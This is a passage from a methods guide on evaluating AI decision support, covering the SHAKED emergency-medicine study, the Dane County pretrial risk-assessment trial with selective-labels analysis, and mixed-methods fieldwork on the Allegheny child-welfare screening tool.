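- whether people handled the input data, and what expertise users needed
- what the AI's output was and how it contributed to decisions
- what errors the AI made and how the researchers identified them, or why they did not look

A separate extension for cluster-randomized trials adds the number of clusters, how the analysis accounted for clustering, and the ICC for each primary outcome. The ICC is especially useful to evaluators planning later trials, who need one to calculate a sample size.

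CONCERN shows why the item on versions matters. The original plan allowed a new version of the model every three months, which would have made it hard to say what the trial had tested. After an interim check, the team kept version 1.5 throughout. The item on errors is easier to satisfy because a trial can define errors narrowly. Rossetti defines a performance error as a failure to produce a score each hour, which would not include a green icon for a patient who was about to collapse.

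Rossetti and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 41 randomized trials of machine learning in health care, none of which met every standard in the CONSORT-AI checklist. The checklist's AI-specific items also don't cover how often people used the tool or how their use changed over time. Without this information, a disappointing result is almost impossible to interpret.

### Offering a tool and using it

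A study in Israel tested SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, with emergency doctors. Yesil (2026) summarizes the study, published in *Nature Medicine*, in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. For four weeks, doctors in one emergency unit had the system and those in a parallel unit did not. The study included 1,138 patients. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

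Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). A doctor with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 39% chance after four hours and a 14% chance after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. But tiredness within a shift can't by itself explain a fall over four weeks, which may owe more to the novelty wearing off. Doctors were also more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, so they seem to have used it where they thought it was worth the time.

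Although Yesil calls the study a trial, it was probably not randomized. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registry entry, apparently for this study, that lists an observational comparison of two wings of the same emergency department. Randomly choosing which wing used the tool would not have helped much, because with only one wing in each arm, researchers cannot separate the tool's effect from other differences between the wings.

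#### Two different effects

The difference between the two units estimates the effect of *offering* the system, whether or not anyone opened it. A manager deciding whether to buy the system needs this figure, since buying it doesn't ensure that staff will use it. A designer may care more about the effect of *using* it. In a randomized trial, researchers usually analyse people in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who ignored the system, because this keeps the groups comparable.

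Comparing cases in which doctors opened the tool with cases in which they didn't would not measure the effect of using it. If doctors open the tool mostly for hard cases, their results will be worse when they use it, even if it helps them every time.

Wang and Baiocchi offer a better method, which focuses on decisions that people change to match the AI's recommendation:

Effect per changed decision = difference in outcomes between the arms ÷ difference in agreement with the AI between the arms

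To calculate agreement in the control arm, the evaluator has to run the software without showing its advice. In the earlier reliance example, the members of Team 1 were right in 80% of cases without the AI and would have agreed with it in 75%. With the AI, they were right in 86% and agreed with it in 87%. The effect per changed decision is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, or one additional correct decision for every two changes. This matches the earlier count of 90 good switches and 30 bad ones. The trial gives this result without requiring people to record a first answer before they see the advice.

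The method assumes that seeing advice never makes anyone less likely to follow it, and that the tool affects outcomes only through the decision. The result applies only to the decisions that people changed. If doctors open a tool for 30% of patients because those are the patients it can help, forcing them to open it for every patient would not triple the benefit.

#### Reading a null result

When a trial finds no significant difference, the evaluator should look at the confidence interval and then trace the steps from advice to outcome.

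| What the data show | What it probably means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The interval includes an improvement worth having | The trial was too small to tell | Collect more data, or choose an outcome that needs fewer cases |
| The interval is narrow and few people used the tool | Offering it in this form does not help | Find out why people ignore it before judging the advice |
| People read the advice but made the same decisions | The advice came too late, or they already knew | Change the timing, or the cases that get advice |
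| Decisions changed but outcomes did not | The changes were no better, or a later step failed | Have experts review the changed decisions, then check the later steps |

Use of the system in SHAKED was low and falling, which is enough to make the result weak evidence about the quality of the advice. The result for consultation time is also less negative than it first appears, because a saving of 10 or 15 minutes is still quite possible. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system (p = 0.077), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer if the analysis used a standard test.

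The developers have claimed more than that. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (July 2026) reported their claim that the system had cut waiting times for specialist consultations by 25 minutes and the time needed to admit patients by an hour. Their figures cover six months of use and include the children's department, so they could differ from the four-week study's for good reasons. But they have no comparison group from the same months, which makes them weaker evidence than even a comparison of two wings.

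## Comparing the person, the AI and the pair when some outcomes are never seen

In the CONCERN and MASAI trials, researchers could find out what happened to patients whatever the staff had decided. In pretrial release, they often cannot, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody observes whether that person would have offended or missed a court date if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives loan approval and hiring as other examples.

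### How court records can favour the wrong side

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, 140 of whom are arrested again before trial. An evaluator then runs an AI on the same cases. The AI would have detained 150 of the 700, including 100 of the 140 who were arrested again. Among the released defendants, the AI is right in 610 cases (100 correct detentions and 510 correct releases), and the judge is right in 560.

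The evaluator can fill in only the first row of this table. The other rows show what might be true of the people the judge detained.

| | Cases | Judge right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by the judge | 700 | 560 (80%) | 610 (87%) |
| Detained by the judge | 300 | 210 (70%) | 110 (37%) |
| All | 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 720 (72%) |

The judge makes better decisions overall, but the AI looks better in the records because they contain all the judge's mistaken releases and none of the correct detentions. The AI does badly on the detained defendants because the judge knew things that were missing from the AI's data, such as a threat described in a police report.

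Comparing the arrest rates of two judges' released defendants doesn't show which judge decides better either. A strict judge who releases only the safest people will have a low rate, however many others that judge detains needlessly.

Researchers often fill in detained people's missing outcomes from those of similar people whom judges released, or use a substitute outcome, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). Filling them in assumes that released and detained people with the same recorded details would behave alike, which is doubtful if judges act on unrecorded information. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are also no similar released people to use, and a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points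 out.

Newer statistical methods have not removed the difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible results when the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. Exact estimates require the assumption that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded details.

### The experiment in Dane County

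A randomized trial of the advice avoids much of this problem. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe one in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. At a first hearing there, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. Cash bail does not always lead to detention, because some people pay it.

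The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores each person's risk of missing court and of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the scores with other considerations to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, and the judge can ignore the recommendation.

A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age they were based on. Nobody except the clerk knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

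The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the cases from the first 12 months, each with a year of follow-up. They included only the first hearing for each person, which left 1,891 cases.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
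| Larger cash bail | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New criminal activity | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent criminal activity | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

On average, the PSA changed neither the decisions nor the outcomes by much. But the decisions could still have improved. If the judge had become stricter with dangerous people and more lenient with harmless ones, the share of signature bonds could have stayed the same.

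Imai and colleagues therefore divided defendants into three groups. "Safe" defendants would commit no misconduct whatever the judge decided, "preventable" defendants would commit it only if released, and "risky" defendants would commit it either way. Useful advice should lead to more lenient decisions for safe defendants and stricter ones for preventable defendants. They estimated that 67% of defendants were safe with respect to missing court, and over 90% with respect to violent crime.

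They found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk, and stricter with men who might commit a violent crime. It therefore seemed to widen an existing gap between the sexes, but it had no clear effect on racial differences among men. Its recommendations looked too harsh unless a new offence is much worse for society than an unnecessarily strict decision.

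Nobody can observe which kind a defendant is, so these estimates depend on the strong assumption that the researchers' data include everything the judge knew that could predict behaviour. This assumption is unlikely to hold, since the judge sometimes heard about a defendant's job and family. When Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis allowing for some hidden information, most results held, but those for women became very uncertain.

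### What randomizing the advice can reveal

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), found a way to compare the judge's decisions with and without the PSA that does not need this assumption. They ask only what each person would do on a signature bond. This is a *potential outcome*, meaning the outcome that would follow from a particular decision, whether or not anyone made it. It determines whether each decision was right:

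| | Would have no new arrest on a signature bond | Would have a new arrest on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge sets a signature bond** | Right release (true negative) | Wrong release (false negative) |
| **Judge sets cash bail** | Needless bail (false positive) | Justified bail (true positive) |

The records show how many releases were right and wrong, but not how many bail decisions were unnecessary, because nobody knows what the people given bail would have done if released on a signature bond.

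Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the *change* in needless bail anyway. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 700 in each would have no new arrest on a signature bond. Without advice, the judge releases 520 of the 700, so 180 get needless bail. With advice, the judge releases 540, so 160 get needless bail. The evaluator can observe the 520 and the 540, but not the 700. If the true number were 650 or 800, needless bail would still fall by 20, as long as the number was the same in both groups. Random assignment ensures this, apart from chance differences.

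If one needless bail does *w* times as much harm as one wrong release, the effect of the advice is:

Change in harm = (wrong releases with advice − wrong releases without) + w × (right releases without advice − right releases with)

(One line of the derivation in the 2025 paper has the last two terms the wrong way round, but its final formula is correct.)

The counts published by Imai and colleagues are enough for a simple version of the calculation for new arrests.

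| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong releases | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Right releases | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Needless bail | unknown | unknown | −0.7 |
| All wrong decisions | unknown | unknown | −1.7 |

The last figure differs from the sum of the others because of rounding. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.0 points fewer wrong decisions to 5.5 points more.

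### What can break the method

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Chance alone determines who sees the advice | Staff steer certain cases into one group |
| Every case could have ended up in either group | The judge always gets the printout for the most serious charges |
| The advice affects the outcome only through the choice between bond and bail | The judge tells the defendant about the score, or the score leads the judge to add monitoring to a signature bond |
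| Advice in one case does not affect decisions in another | The judge learns the scoring pattern and applies it to cases without a printout |

The numbering of cases makes the first two assumptions safe in Dane County. The third is more doubtful because the analysis ignores other conditions the judge could set, such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone. If the PSA led to more monitoring of people on signature bonds, and that monitoring prevented offences, part of the change in outcomes would not be due to the choice of bail.

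### Why the AI alone can only be bounded

No defendant in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone. But staff calculated its recommendation for every case, so an evaluator can still compare the PSA with the judge. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

In the group without the printout, the judge and the PSA disagreed in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of these, the judge set a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended bail, so the records show how these people behaved on a signature bond. In the other 89, the judge set bail where the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, so the records don't show how these people would have behaved on a signature bond.

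Suppose 60 of the 195 were arrested again. Following the PSA would have avoided those 60 wrong releases but imposed needless bail on the other 135. For the 89, the evaluator can calculate only the two extremes.

| PSA alone compared with the judge | If none of the 89 would have a new arrest | If all 89 would have one |
|---|---|---|
| Needless bail | 46 more | 135 more |
| Wrong releases | 60 fewer | 29 more |
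| All wrong decisions | 14 fewer | 164 more |

The PSA would certainly impose more needless bail than the judge, but it might not make more errors in total, so the conclusion depends on how much each kind of error matters. Even in its best case, the PSA does more harm than the judge if one needless bail is more than 1.3 times as bad as one wrong release (60 ÷ 46). No weighting could prove the PSA better, because in its worst case it makes more errors of both kinds.

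Using both groups narrows the range. In the group with the printout, only 70 of 948 cases have the missing outcome, and because cases were assigned to the groups at random, the evaluator can use whichever group gives the tighter limit. The range is narrow when the AI recommends release in few of the cases where the judge sets bail. Estimates from real data also need a margin for sampling error added to the range.

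### The advice made no clear difference

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the PSA on wrong releases, needless bail or the two combined. They also found no clear evidence that the judge overrode the PSA in the right cases. The trial therefore gives no sign that the judge and the PSA together outperformed both the judge alone and the PSA alone.

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the trial was too small to show much about the quality of the advice. The judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. If the printout never pushed the judge away from a recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18. Even if every change had been an improvement, wrong decisions would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 7 points in the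 simple calculation above. Adjusting for the details of each case, as they did, usually narrows the margin somewhat. A simple comparison would need about 11,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point improvement.

They also used the data to look for cases where the PSA might help. The best rule they found was to show it only when the scores for missing court and new crime were relatively high and the violence flag was on. This rule would reduce wrong decisions by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

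### Replacing the judge would mean more needless bail

The results for the PSA alone are clearer. It would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge, while the difference in wrong releases was generally not significant. Whether the judge is better overall depends on the outcome and on the weight of each error. The judge clearly does less harm than the PSA if one needless bail counts at least:

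- 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a new arrest
- 1.63 times as much as one release followed by a missed court date
- 0.35 times as much as one release followed by a new violent arrest

The first figure comes from the 2025 paper and the other two from an earlier version (2024). Below these thresholds, the data cannot show which is better. The PSA alone was never clearly better, even when the researchers treated a needless bail as only a hundredth as bad as a wrong release.

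The abstract's statement that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance" is therefore a little too strong. If both errors count equally, the overall result for new arrests is ambiguous, although the PSA was significantly less accurate for non-white defendants. For violent arrests, the judge is clearly better if both errors count equally, but the data don't support that conclusion if a violent crime counts as ten times as bad as imposing bail needlessly.

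The same method can test an AI that was not part of the trial, if evaluators can run it on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too chose needless bail much more often than the judge did. The test used one prompt and a model that is now old, and the prompt left out the police officer's account, which the judge had read. A newer model with the full file might do much better, and an evaluator could test this without running another trial.

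### Objections to the Dane County results

The results come from few decision-makers. Both papers describe comparing the same judge's decisions with and without the PSA, but Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refers to court commissioners in the plural. Either way, the confidence intervals apply to how these people would decide similar cases, not to how judges in general would. Someone new to the job might rely on the PSA much more. Local rules also matter. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen, so cash bail may keep more people in jail there than elsewhere.

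The 2025 paper uses interim data covering only about 40% of the trial's cases and presents its results as an illustration of the method. A court deciding whether to use the PSA should start with the trial team's final report, which the team had already summarized for the county in January 2024 (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Ben-Michael and colleagues call their data "slightly updated", but the share of people who missed a court date is 18%, compared with 29% in the earlier paper, so the results for that outcome need particular caution.

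On 3 January 2020, before the planned two years of follow-up were over, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). This left no comparison group, so later changes in how judges use the PSA are much harder to measure.

**Arrest records miss some offences.** Suppose 100 people would offend if released, but police would catch only 60. If the judge sets bail for one of the other 40, the analysis counts that bail as needless. Comparing the judge with and without advice is still fair if the outcome of interest is arrests, because both groups of cases have the same flaw. Comparing the judge with the AI is harder to defend, since a tool designed to predict arrests has an advantage over a judge who is trying to prevent offences. If police arrest one racial group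 more readily for the same behaviour, harsh treatment of that group will also look more accurate than it is.

**Bail may not prevent a new arrest.** The method counts bail as justified whenever the person would have had a new arrest on a signature bond. But of the 481 people who got cash bail, 110 were involved in new criminal activity anyway. For some of them, bail may have been a burden that protected no one. Separating these cases from those where bail would prevent an arrest requires the stronger assumptions that Imai and colleagues made.

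As in any trial that randomizes cases, the judge may have carried habits from one group of cases to the other, which could hide an effect of the PSA. Including only each person's first hearing prevents carry-over between hearings for the same defendant, but the judge can still learn from earlier cases. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over and found none. However, Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it and that neither paper models the effects of repeated exposure. A county with only a few judges could not solve this problem by randomizing judges instead.

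### Other work with missing outcomes

| Work | Decision that hides the outcome | What nobody learns |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | The bank rejects an application | Whether the person would have repaid |
| Hiring | The employer rejects a candidate | How well they would have done the job |
| Child protection | The agency removes a child | Whether the child would have been safe at home |
| Medical testing | The doctor does not order a test | Whether the patient had the disease |

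An evaluator can use the Dane County method in all four fields if the records show what happened after the opposite decision. Banks can meet this condition easily because they know whether their borrowers repaid. Child protection agencies find it much harder because abuse at home can go unreported. A child may therefore appear safe in the records when they are not, and random assignment cannot correct this.

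In some fields, the evaluator can also collect some of the missing information. A hospital could offer the test to a random sample of patients whose doctors saw no need for it, and a bank could approve a small random share of the applications it would normally reject. Even a few hundred such cases would narrow the range for the AI alone, because they would show how often people and the AI are wrong when the outcome is normally not recorded. Courts and child-protection agencies have fewer options, since they cannot release dangerous people or return children to unsafe homes just to learn what would happen.

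## Combining numbers with observation and interviews

The Dane County figures suggest that the printout changed few of the judge's decisions, but they cannot show why. The judge may have ignored the scores, in which case the court could present them differently, or may have read them and learned nothing new, in which case the court could stop using them. Watching hearings and interviewing the judge could help tell these explanations apart. A mixed-methods study can combine the numbers and the fieldwork in several ways.

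### Four designs

| Design | Order of work | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Both strands at once | Time is short | A surprising number arrives too late for anyone to ask about it |
| Explanatory sequential | Numbers first, then interviews to explain them | Logs or case records already exist | People explain decisions they have forgotten or never made |
| Exploratory sequential | Fieldwork first, then measures built from it | Nobody knows yet what to measure | The measures suit only the few sites visited |
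| Process evaluation | Fieldwork and usage records inside a trial | A trial is going ahead | Observers change how people use the tool |

A hospital with a year of logs can start by analyzing them. If night staff reject twice as much advice as day staff, the interviewer knows whom to ask and what to ask about. A child-welfare office that has never used AI has no such logs, so it should begin with fieldwork. Sivaraman and colleagues also began with fieldwork in their intensive care research, and used their ward visits to choose which cases and displays to test next.

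An evaluator with only a few months may have to collect performance data at the same time as observations and interviews. In that case, it helps to save a few interviews until someone has looked at the first numbers.

### A process evaluation inside a trial

A process evaluation records what happened to the tool while the trial was running.

| What to record | From logs and records | From observation and interviews |
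|---|---|---|
| **Reach:** which eligible cases got advice | Share of cases with a score, by site and type of patient | Why some cases never got one |
| **Actual use:** whether anyone took the advice into account | Share of scores that someone opened before the decision | Whether the person who opened the score also made the decision |
| **Adaptation:** what people changed | Software versions, thresholds, silenced alerts | Workarounds, such as one nurse checking alerts for the whole ward |
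| **Context:** what else affected the work | Staffing, occupancy and other new projects, week by week | What managers tell staff about the tool |

The first two rows can show how large the tool's effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 eligible patients in the AI arm. The tool produces a score for 900, and staff open 540 of these scores, but only 360 before making the decision. Unless colleagues tell each other the scores, the tool can influence at most 36% of decisions. If it corrects a wrong decision in 10% of the cases where staff open the score in time, the share of correct decisions across the whole arm rises by 3.6 percentage points. A trial needs about 200 patients per arm to detect a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 90%, but about 1,800 to detect a rise to 83.6%.

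Observers should visit the control arm too, because usual practice can also change during a trial. They should write their account of how staff used the tool before they see the outcomes, because if they know that the trial failed, they will tend to find reasons for failure in whatever they saw. They should report dangers immediately, but if they also help staff use the tool better, the trial will measure the combined effect of the tool and their help.

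### Joining the two strands

Many studies collect both numbers and fieldwork, then report them in separate chapters. To prevent this, the evaluator can write a short list of questions at the start and decide which numbers and which fieldwork will help answer each one. For the question "Do nurses notice wrong advice?", the number might be the share of wrong recommendations they reject, and the fieldwork might cover what they check before rejecting one.

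The evaluator can also use the logs to choose whom to interview, since volunteers often have unusually strong opinions. In a trial where 40 clinicians have the tool, the evaluator could invite the four who follow its advice most, the four who follow it least and the four whose use has fallen furthest, plus a few from the middle. Each would discuss one of their recent cases in which they followed the advice and one in which they rejected it. The evaluator should promise not to tell managers who took part or what anyone said, since people who fear a reprimand will describe the official procedure instead of what they actually do.

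The usual tool for combining the results is a *joint display*, a table that puts each number beside the field finding on the same question and states whether the finding supports, explains or contradicts the number. If a cell is empty, the evaluator knows what to look for next.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced this tool at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor makes the decision. The tool draws on county data such as past reports, criminal records and use of public health services. Its first version predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years and whether the child would enter foster care in that time. It showed a single score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in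 the report. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could override this.

#### What the records showed about wrong scores

For more than a year, a software fault fed the tool wrong data on some families, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Doing this deliberately would be unethical. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using records of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

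The tool changed which families the county investigated. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, while the overall share stayed at around 45%. But workers did not follow the scores blindly. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory label, but 57% of those given it by mistake. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others.

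These figures alone may overstate how well workers guard against software errors. The county still investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken label. The "correct" score is only what the tool would have shown without the fault, and it could itself be wrong about the family. The records also don't show whether a worker noticed an error or paid little attention to any score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that workers caught errors because they could still see the original records and had learned the job without the tool. The researchers asked whether newer staff would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for concern. Less-experienced workers made decisions that were closer to the tool's scores than did senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived.

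#### What workers know, and the pressure to agree

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions.

The workers often had information that the tool lacked. In one case, the score seemed to be high because of the father's record, but the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Parents in custody disputes sometimes reported each other repeatedly, which raised the score without any new danger to the child. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative staying with the family. These cases make it more plausible that workers in the earlier period had caught wrong scores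 by checking them against other information.

The fieldwork also showed that workers sometimes agreed with the tool for reasons other than trust. They knew of monthly meetings where analysts discussed how often staff had overridden the mandatory label. Some said they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgment, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Overriding also meant writing a justification, which workers found tedious and doubted anyone would use.

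The county had told staff little about how the tool worked so they could not manipulate it. Workers instead made a game of guessing scores in advance, and reran the tool with a family member left out to see what changed. Some of their conclusions were wrong. For example, many believed that every additional person in a report raised the score, when more children lowered it.

Interviews alone would have made the tool seem unimportant, because most workers said it played only a minor part in their decisions. One screener said it had never changed any of their recommendations. The researchers then watched this person switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a score that was high, but too low for the mandatory label.

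#### Racial gaps with and without workers' judgment

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) used an explanatory sequential design. The researchers first calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every family with a score of 15 or more and no others. Then they visited the hotline in July 2021, showed workers the figures and asked what might explain them.

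The county sent corrected data after publication was under way. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with them in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows the share of Black children investigated minus the share of white children investigated, in percentage points.

| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 11.3 | 7.8 |
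| Workers with the tool | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 20 | 18 |

In both the original and the corrected data, the tool alone would have produced a much larger gap than workers did. But the tool alone was 4.5% more accurate than workers with the tool in the original data and 2% less accurate in the corrected data, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. The accuracy measure was doubtful anyway, because an investigation itself affects whether a child enters foster care, a problem known as selective labels.

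Most workers thought the tool overrated families with a long history of public services, criminal records or past reports, and they gave this history less weight when it had no bearing on the current allegation. Since Black families more often have such a history, this would narrow the racial gap. Someone who had only the numbers might conclude instead that workers were deliberately balancing the figures by race. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome", although five screeners said they did take racial bias in reporting into account.

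These explanations are plausible but weaker than they look. The decisions dated from 2016 to 2018, and at least four of the nine screeners had been in the job for three years or less, so those screeners were explaining other people's decisions. By 2021 the screeners were using a different version of the tool. The researchers also showed workers a flattering result before asking about it. Evaluators should ask for people's own accounts before showing them the figures.

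#### Did the tool widen the gap or narrow it?

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the tool-alone comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020, and estimated that it narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points. The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, or 48%. For removals, they could also use a comparison group of reports that the law required the county to investigate with or without the tool.

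The two findings are compatible, because one compares workers using the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with workers before the tool was introduced. Suppose, for example, that 60% of Black children and 40% of white children have high scores. Before the tool, workers investigate 65% of high-scoring Black children, 50% of high-scoring white children and 30% of all other children, so the overall investigation rate is 13 points higher for Black children than for white children. With the tool, workers investigate 65% of high-scoring white children too, and the gap falls to 7 points. If the county had investigated every child with a high score and no others, the gap would have been 20 points.

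Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated among high-risk reports, where the mandatory label applied. The size of the effect is less certain, because the corrected data in the table show a fall of only 0.7 points, though over fewer years and without the same statistical adjustments. A before-and-after comparison is also valid only if nothing else changed the gap at the same time. Vaithianathan, one of Rittenhouse's co-authors, helped develop the tool.

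A randomized trial by Grimon and Mills in another agency, summarized by Rittenhouse and colleagues, provides better evidence that such scores can help. Giving workers access to a score reduced both racial gaps in contact with the agency and hospital stays for child injuries. But only 4% of the children were Black, so the result on race may not carry over to Allegheny, where more than half of reports involve a Black child.

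#### Separate contracts and a new version

Allegheny County commissioned a process evaluation from a consulting firm and an impact evaluation from a Stanford researcher under separate contracts, according to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) shows that the process evaluators examined, for example, whether screeners searched the records more thoroughly when the tool's score was high. Separate contracts can keep evaluators independent, but someone then needs to be responsible for comparing their results.

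The second version, which Allegheny County (2019) dates to December 2018, stopped using welfare records and added birth records and broad categories of allegation. Rittenhouse and colleagues still described the tool in the present tense in 2026, which suggests it is still in use but doesn't show which version staff have now. The figures on wrong scores and on the tool alone all come from the first version.

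### The Allegheny findings in a joint display

| Question | Number | Field finding | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do workers catch wrong scores? | They investigated 57% of families with a mistaken mandatory label, and 66% of all families with the label | Workers check the score against the allegation and the family's situation | The fieldwork **explains** how they could catch errors, but nobody observed them during the fault |
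| Do workers agree with high scores because they trust them? | Investigations of the highest-risk families rose from 58% to 71% | Some workers follow high scores to avoid criticism | The fieldwork **explains** part of the rise and warns against reading it as trust |
| Does the score change decisions? | The same rise from 58% to 71% | Some workers say it never changes theirs | The interviews **contradict** the number |
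| Do workers narrow the tool's racial gap? | 7 points with workers, 18 for the tool alone | Workers discount past contact with public services | The fieldwork **supports** the number and suggests a cause |
| Who predicts better? | The answer reversed when the data changed | Workers judge immediate danger, while the tool predicts two years ahead | The fieldwork **explains** why neither answer would settle who decides better |

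The display also suggests an improvement that neither strand would have alone. If workers catch errors by using their own information, a manager who discourages overrides weakens that protection. Reviewing whether individual overrides were justified would be safer than counting them.

### When the strands contradict each other

1. **Check that both strands describe the same thing.** They may cover different people, months, software versions or steps in the decision.
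2. **Check the number.** Look for missing cases, changed definitions and duplicate records. In Allegheny, errors in the variable that identified each child contributed to the misleading first results.
3. **Check the field finding.** Separate what people said from what observers saw, and ask who was absent.
4. **List the explanations that would make both true**, and write down what else you would expect to see under each.
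5. **Test them**, first on the data you have and then with a few more observations or interviews.
6. **If the contradiction remains, report both findings** and say which decision depends on the answer.

The screeners who said that the score never changed their decisions may have been right. In that case, their recommendations stayed the same, and investigations rose because supervisors, who decide last, overruled more of those recommendations. Or the screeners may have changed their recommendations and then forgotten or denied it. The observed change supports this second explanation, but it is a single case. The county could find out which explanation is correct by logging each screener's recommendation before and after the score appears.

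Evaluators should not automatically trust a number, because even an accurate log can be misleading. For example, a log may show that a nurse closed an alert after four seconds, but not that they did so because they already knew the answer.

### Three radiology departments in one hospital

Fieldwork can also show that similar figures have different causes. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and estimate bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured.

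In all three departments, the AI's results often conflicted with the radiologist's first judgment and came with no explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer consistently took the results into account, and they worked to relate them to what they knew and saw. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not incorporate the AI's results into their final judgments.

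A log that records only the AI's result and the final diagnosis doesn't show whether a radiologist examined the AI's finding and agreed with it, or ignored it and happened to reach the same answer. An observer should therefore note what people do in the minute after the AI gives a result that differs from their own, including whether they return to the image or move on.

The departments had different tools and different tasks, so we cannot tell whether the breast and bone-age radiologists would have benefited from copying the lung radiologists. Checking every disagreement also takes time, and fieldwork of this kind cannot show whether the checking made lung diagnoses more accurate. Measuring that would require a reference standard and a comparison of decisions made with and without the tool.

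### Attitudes are not use

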